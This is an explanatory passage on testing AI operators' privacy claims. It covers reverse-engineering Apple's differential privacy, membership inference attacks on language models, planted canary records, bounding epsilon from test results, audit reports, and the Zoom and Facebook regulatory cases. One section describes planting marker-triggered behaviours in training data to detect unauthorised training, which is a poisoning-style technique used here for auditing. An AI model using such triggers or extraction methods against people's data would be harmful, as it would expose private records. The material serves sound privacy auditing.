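Researchers can take apart any program that runs on users' devices, because the company has to give users a copy. In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data about how people used its products, such as which emoji they typed. Each device would add random noise to its data before sending it, much as the patients in the coin-flip survey do. Apple did not publish the value of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*,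 worked it out from the software.

Researchers examined a Mac program that prepares reports for Apple. They translated parts of the compiled code into a more readable form, watched the program run, and read its settings files and reports. They also changed some settings to see what happened. The privacy loss for each item was 1 or 2, which was normal by research standards, but a device could send several items a day, and the losses add up.

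| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links to pages inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

The allowance was renewed every day, and a device could save what it hadn't used. Privacy losses were lower than the settings permitted because the links feature didn't yet work on Macs. Tang and colleagues put the actual maximum ε at 6 a day on a Mac and 14 on an iPhone. Even at 6 a day, simple addition gives 42 after a week, and with an ε of 8 an attacker can already be 99.97% certain. Apple sent the reports without names or device numbers, which may have reduced the risk in practice, but Tang and colleagues left that question for later research.

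A figure of 1 or 2 per item was therefore accurate but misleading. Outsiders could discover this only because the noise was added on the user's computer. They could not see what Apple did with the reports on its servers. They confirmed that the program used the ε in its settings, but found it difficult to check from compiled code that the noise-adding methods were correct.

Tang and colleagues warned that Apple could raise its limits on privacy loss without anyone knowing. In a test version of the next iPhone software, they found that the daily limit had risen by at least 29. They noticed because they were already examining the software, which an ordinary user would have had no reason to do.

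A clinic could hire someone to examine its records software in the same way, for instance to confirm that it removes the patient's name before sending a request. If the supplier removes names on its own servers, the examiner cannot check the removal at the clinic.

### Membership tests

A membership test is meant to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried this on models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records. Membership can be sensitive by itself, because anyone who learns that a woman's record was used to train a fertility clinic's model also learns that she was a patient there.

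*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a very simple way to test whether a text was in a model's training data. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on the examples it learns from, so the tester guesses that the text was included if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

Some texts are so easy to predict that a model would have a low loss on them even if it had never seen them, such as "please call me back". Stronger tests account for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the tested model resembles.

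Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how well an attack can tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. Under typical training conditions, the score stayed below 70%, with 69.9% on a model with 85 million parameters and 55.3% on one with about a billion. Repetition made the attack more successful, and the score rose from 62% to 74% when a small model saw half as much text twice.

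Hayes and colleagues also found that the success of membership tests did not correlate with the success of attempts to make a model reproduce its training data. A clinic that tried only one could miss a leak that the other would reveal.

An outsider usually can't train reference models for a commercial system, and the obvious shortcut, comparing texts the model was trained on with newer texts, can report a leak that doesn't exist. Suppose a tester uses books published before 2020, which the model learned from, and books published after 2023, which it can't have seen. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that changes in vocabulary and topics would let the tester tell the two groups apart even if the model revealed nothing.

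Cebere and colleagues propose a correction. They first estimate how easily someone could separate the two groups from the texts alone, then count only how much access to the model improves on that. Their method needs no access to the training process, and it gave useful results on GPT-2, a small language model. It requires some texts that the tester knows were in the training data, and it loses power when the two groups are very different.

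A patient who suspects that an operator trained a model on her message has an even harder task, because she has to prove that one particular text was used. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary membership tests can't provide such proof. She would need to know how often the test gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on her message. To measure that, she would need copies of the same model trained without it, which nobody outside the company can make.

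### Planted records

Zhang and colleagues recommend planted records, often called canaries, as one way around this problem. The tester invents a record, keeps it out of circulation and places it where only the suspected use could bring it into a model.

Suppose the clinic invents a patient and gives her a random six-digit reference number. It sends her messages through the assistant, then waits for the operator to release a new model. If the operator reveals the model's probabilities for possible next words, the clinic can rank all million possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model had not been trained on the record, the right number would rank among the top 1,000 one time in 1,000. The clinic knows this error rate without training any models, because it chose the number at random.

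The clinic can also use planted records to measure leakage from a model fine-tuned for it. The clinic supplies the training messages, so it can write 1,000 false ones and include each only if a coin toss comes up heads. The rest serve as a comparison. If the finished model predicts the included messages much better than the others, it has retained something about them. Only chance separates the two groups, so this test avoids the problem with the old and new books.

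### Turning a test into a limit on ε

The definition of differential privacy applies to any set of possible outputs. A tester can choose the set of models for which the test answers "yes, this record was in the training data". The probability of a yes is the true-positive rate if the record was there and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. Under the definition, the first can be at most e^ε times the second, plus δ. Rearranging gives

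ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a test recognises 60% of the models trained with a record and wrongly accuses 5% of those trained without it. If δ is tiny, the ratio is 12 and its logarithm is about 2.5, so ε must be at least 2.5. A supplier that claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because that guarantee would let a test with 5% false positives recognise at most about 14% of the models.

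These percentages are exact only if the tester has tried an unlimited number of models. With 20 models of each kind, the tester might have seen 12 correct accusations and one false one. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as close as 36% and 25%, which proves only that ε is at least 0.4 and so doesn't disprove the claimed ε of 1. With 1,000 models of each kind and the same percentages, the lower limit rises to about 2.2, which is high enough to disprove the claim.

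Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method to refute a published guarantee. The system they tested, Backpropagation Clipping, learned to recognise handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than earlier systems. They took these steps:

1. They chose one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a small checkerboard pattern to make it more distinctive.
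2. They trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 images, and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one.
3. They measured each model's loss on the altered image, and guessed that the model had seen it if the loss was below 2.64. They had chosen this threshold with a separate set of models, which they then discarded.
4. The test correctly identified 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and wrongly accused 174 of those that had not.
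5. They allowed for sampling error by lowering the first number to 4,491 and raising the second to 274. The formula then gave an ε above 2.79.

The test identified 5% of the models that had been trained on the image. With so few false positives, it could have identified only about 0.2% of them if the claimed ε of 0.21 were correct. Tramèr and colleagues were therefore more than 99.99999999% confident that the claim was false.

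The cause was a programming error. The software divided by the batch size once too often when it calculated how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to fix the error. Two of them, Near and Darais, later co-wrote NIST's guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims.

Tramèr and colleagues trained far more models than they needed to refute the differential privacy claim. About 1,000 would have been enough to refute it with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken roughly eight hours on one graphics processor. They also note that failing to refute the claim would not have confirmed it, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible record and they had tried only a few.

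### Audits of large models

Training 1,000 copies of a large language model for a test is impractical, so recent audits plant many records in a single training run and use statistical methods designed for that case. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that these audits need much less computation but still detect less leakage than audits with many runs. One reason is that the planted records interfere with one another.

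In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that they had fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. They used a language model to write 6,000 strange but mostly grammatical messages, planted half of them in the training data and kept the other half out for comparison. In the main experiment, each planted message appeared ten times, and these copies made up 6.4% of the training data. A real developer would probably plant fewer to avoid making the model worse.

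As planted records, the strange messages revealed more leakage than random words, real emails or invented personal details in a fixed format. They also leaked from some models trained with differential privacy for which the other kinds of planted record showed no significant effect. An auditor who used only those other kinds might have reported that these models were safe.

Mitchell and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 artificial emails and trained a second model only on those. The second model could still complete some of the planted messages. A clinic that published artificial messages instead of its model would therefore considerably reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

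*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found a similar weakness in tests of image models. Better-designed planted records raised the measured ε to several times the earlier figures because they revealed leakage that the earlier tests had missed.

Audits still detect much less privacy loss than the guarantees allow. According to *UniAud* (2025), the best earlier audits that could only query a model found an ε of about 1.3 where the guarantee was 4, and audits with access to the training process found about 2.2. An ε of 1.3 would limit an attacker who starts with even odds to 79% certainty, while an ε of 4 permits 98%. The true protection could be anywhere between the two. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call a low result necessary but often insufficient evidence that a model is private, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD.

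Access to the code makes errors easier to find. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes testing each noise-adding step of a program separately and combining the results, without relying on the program's own calculation of ε. A supplier could let the clinic's expert run these tests under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing its software.

### Has the operator trained on customers' documents?

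A promise not to train on customers' data is harder to test when the operator uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. This training changes how the model responds more than the facts it retains, so a planted reference number may not show up in its answers. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) instead plant data meant to teach the model a particular behavior.

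The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives good ratings to answers that include something odd, such as a particular run of emoji. If the operator trains on both the documents and the ratings, the model may learn to connect the marker with the emoji. The auditor later uploads new documents, with and without the marker, and checks whether the marker makes the emoji more likely to appear.

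Chen and colleagues trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half of them in breach of the supposed promise. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the compliant models, the test detected 67% of the non-compliant ones for question answering and 60% for meeting summarisation. The 67% figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 33% to 77%.

A positive result would be weak evidence against an operator that auditors had no other reason to suspect. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 operators break the promise. The test would correctly flag about 34 of them, but it would also flag 95 of the 950 that keep it, so only about a quarter of the flagged operators would be violators. A negative result would be weak evidence too, since about a third of the violators would pass.

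The experiment was also easier than a real audit. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using models they knew to be honest, which an outsider wouldn't have. Planted conversations made up 1% of the training examples left after any filtering. In published training sets of this kind, 1% would be about 300 to 1,400 conversations. A determined auditor could produce that many, but a clinic could hardly do so alongside its regular work.

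Operators can also restrict such tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) notes that terms of service may forbid automated use of a chatbot's website, even for research. The researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the services. At that rate, asking one question about each of Mitchell and colleagues' 6,000 messages would take five days. As the title suggests, testers also can't assume that results from an operator's API apply to its chatbot.

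### Auditors with inside access

An auditor given access by the company can examine servers, staff permissions and internal records that outside tests cannot reach. Apple commissions such an audit of Private Cloud Compute and publishes a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. The reports follow the SOC 3 format of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Hiring an outside firm goes beyond what NIST's MEASURE 1.3 requires, under which a company's own staff can also serve as assessors.

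The reports cover how Apple prepares its servers for use. A server needs a certificate before it can receive requests, and members of three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing it. The server must first pass five checks meant to confirm that its hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered it since it left the factory. EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Attestation assumes that the chip signing the statement is in a genuine server, and EY's conclusion supports that assumption.

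The examination left out a good deal that matters to users:

- It did not assess the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.
- It did not cover users' own devices, although these have to check each server before they send anything.
- It did not test physical security at the three companies that house some of Apple's servers. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports instead.
- It used the accountants' criteria for security, confidentiality and accurate processing, but not their separate criteria for privacy. Apple's management chose which to include.

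The description of the system also doesn't mention Google's data centres, because Apple announced that expansion only after the period ended. The omission of physical security matters because most of the recent attacks on enclaves began with physical access to the server, though they targeted Intel's and AMD's chips, not Apple's.

EY wrote the report for Apple's management, some of its business customers and members of its security research programme. A notice at the front states that other readers may not rely on it. A patient can download the report but would have no claim against EY if it were wrong.

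A company can receive a favourable privacy audit despite a serious failure, as Facebook did. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The assessors' conclusion did not reveal this, and the public learned the scale of the problem only from newspaper reports in March 2018.

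Auditors of this kind mostly test whether a company follows the controls it has described, so they may never look at a use of data that the description leaves out. The clinic could negotiate a more direct test. It could send an invented patient's message through the service, wait until the deletion deadline had passed, and have an auditor search the operator's logs and backups for the patient's name. This would test whether the message had been deleted, though the auditor could still miss a copy in a system that the operator didn't disclose.

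### False claims and the burden of proof

Regulators can demand documents that a company would not show its customers. But their investigations often begin with someone else's discovery, as did the US case against the videoconferencing company Zoom. In March 2020, the news site The Intercept reported that Zoom could in theory access its customers' meetings, even though the company advertised end-to-end encryption (Fortune, 2020).

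The FTC alleged that Zoom had misled users in this way since at least 2016. Zoom kept keys that could have let it see and hear meetings, and some people used the service to discuss their health. The FTC also alleged that some recordings stayed on Zoom's servers unencrypted for up to 60 days, although Zoom had said it encrypted them as soon as a meeting ended. The service grew from 10 million users in December 2019 to 300 million by April 2020.

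Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, so no court decided whether they were true. The FTC finalized the settlement in January 2021 by a 3–2 vote. The settlement forbids Zoom to misrepresent its privacy and security practices and requires an independent assessment every two years. According to Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020), the assessments continue for 20 years and Zoom paid no money. The two dissenting commissioners thought the settlement too weak. The settlement relies on the same kind of periodic assessment that had failed to alert Facebook's users.

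The case did change Zoom's product. Zoom bought an encryption company and introduced real end-to-end encryption in October 2020, after the press reports but before the settlement. A precise technical claim exposes an AI operator to a legal risk that a vague one doesn't, because a regulator can disprove "Nobody at our company can read your messages" but not "we take your privacy seriously." A clinic should therefore ask the operator for the precise claim in writing.

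European law can put the burden of proof on the company. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) answered a question from Ireland's data protection authority about whether an AI model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, but does still apply to any personal data people send to the model.

According to the EDPB, authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data from the model's parameters or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The EDPB calls an acceptable likelihood "insignificant" but doesn't give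 a percentage.

The EDPB agrees with the researchers that a model's resistance to well-known attacks doesn't show that it would resist others. Authorities should therefore also examine how the company chose its data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and who tested the model, when and how. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the authority hasn't extracted anyone's data from the model.

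This matters to a European clinic that buys a model as well as to the company that trained it. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the buyer to have made an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, for instance by looking for a ruling against the developer. A patient benefits because an authority can demand the developer's test reports, which she could not obtain herself. But the opinion doesn't help her find out whether an operator saved a message she sent.

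### Matching methods to promises

A tester can't establish that an operator keeps nothing by asking its model questions. Suppose two operators run the same model with the same settings. One discards each message after replying, and the other saves a copy to a disk that the model never reads. Both models will give the same range of answers to any question, so the tester can't tell the operators apart from the answers, however many questions they ask. Response times might not reveal the copying either, because the second operator could make its copies later from another machine.

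Asking the model about data retention doesn't help either. It can't inspect the other software on the server, so its answer comes from its training or from the operator's instructions.

An outside test can reveal that an operator kept a copy of a message only if the operator uses the copy in a way outsiders can detect. If the operator trains a model on it, a record planted in the message may reveal the training. If a clinic hides a fake password in the message and an employee or a thief uses it, the clinic will know that somebody read the message. If nothing happens, the clinic can't tell whether the operator deleted the message or stored it without using it.

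The table compares the methods for the four promises that operators most often make. Attestation here includes published software that researchers have examined.

| Promise | Examining the user's side | Querying the model | Auditor with inside access | Legal investigation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Only if the message never leaves the user's side | Can't confirm it | Can check the systems and dates examined | Can uncover stored copies afterwards | Good evidence for the attested server only |
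| Not used for training | Only if the message never leaves the user's side | Can expose a breach but can't confirm the promise | Can trace the sources of training data | Can demand training records | Indirect evidence, if the server can't pass messages on |
| Not read by staff | Can show whether the message leaves encrypted, and with whose key | Can't confirm it | Can check permissions and access logs | Can question staff and demand logs | Good evidence, unless someone defeats the hardware |
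| Deleted | Can't confirm it | Can't confirm it | Can search known storage and backups | Can uncover surviving copies | Good evidence for the attested server, but not for copies elsewhere |
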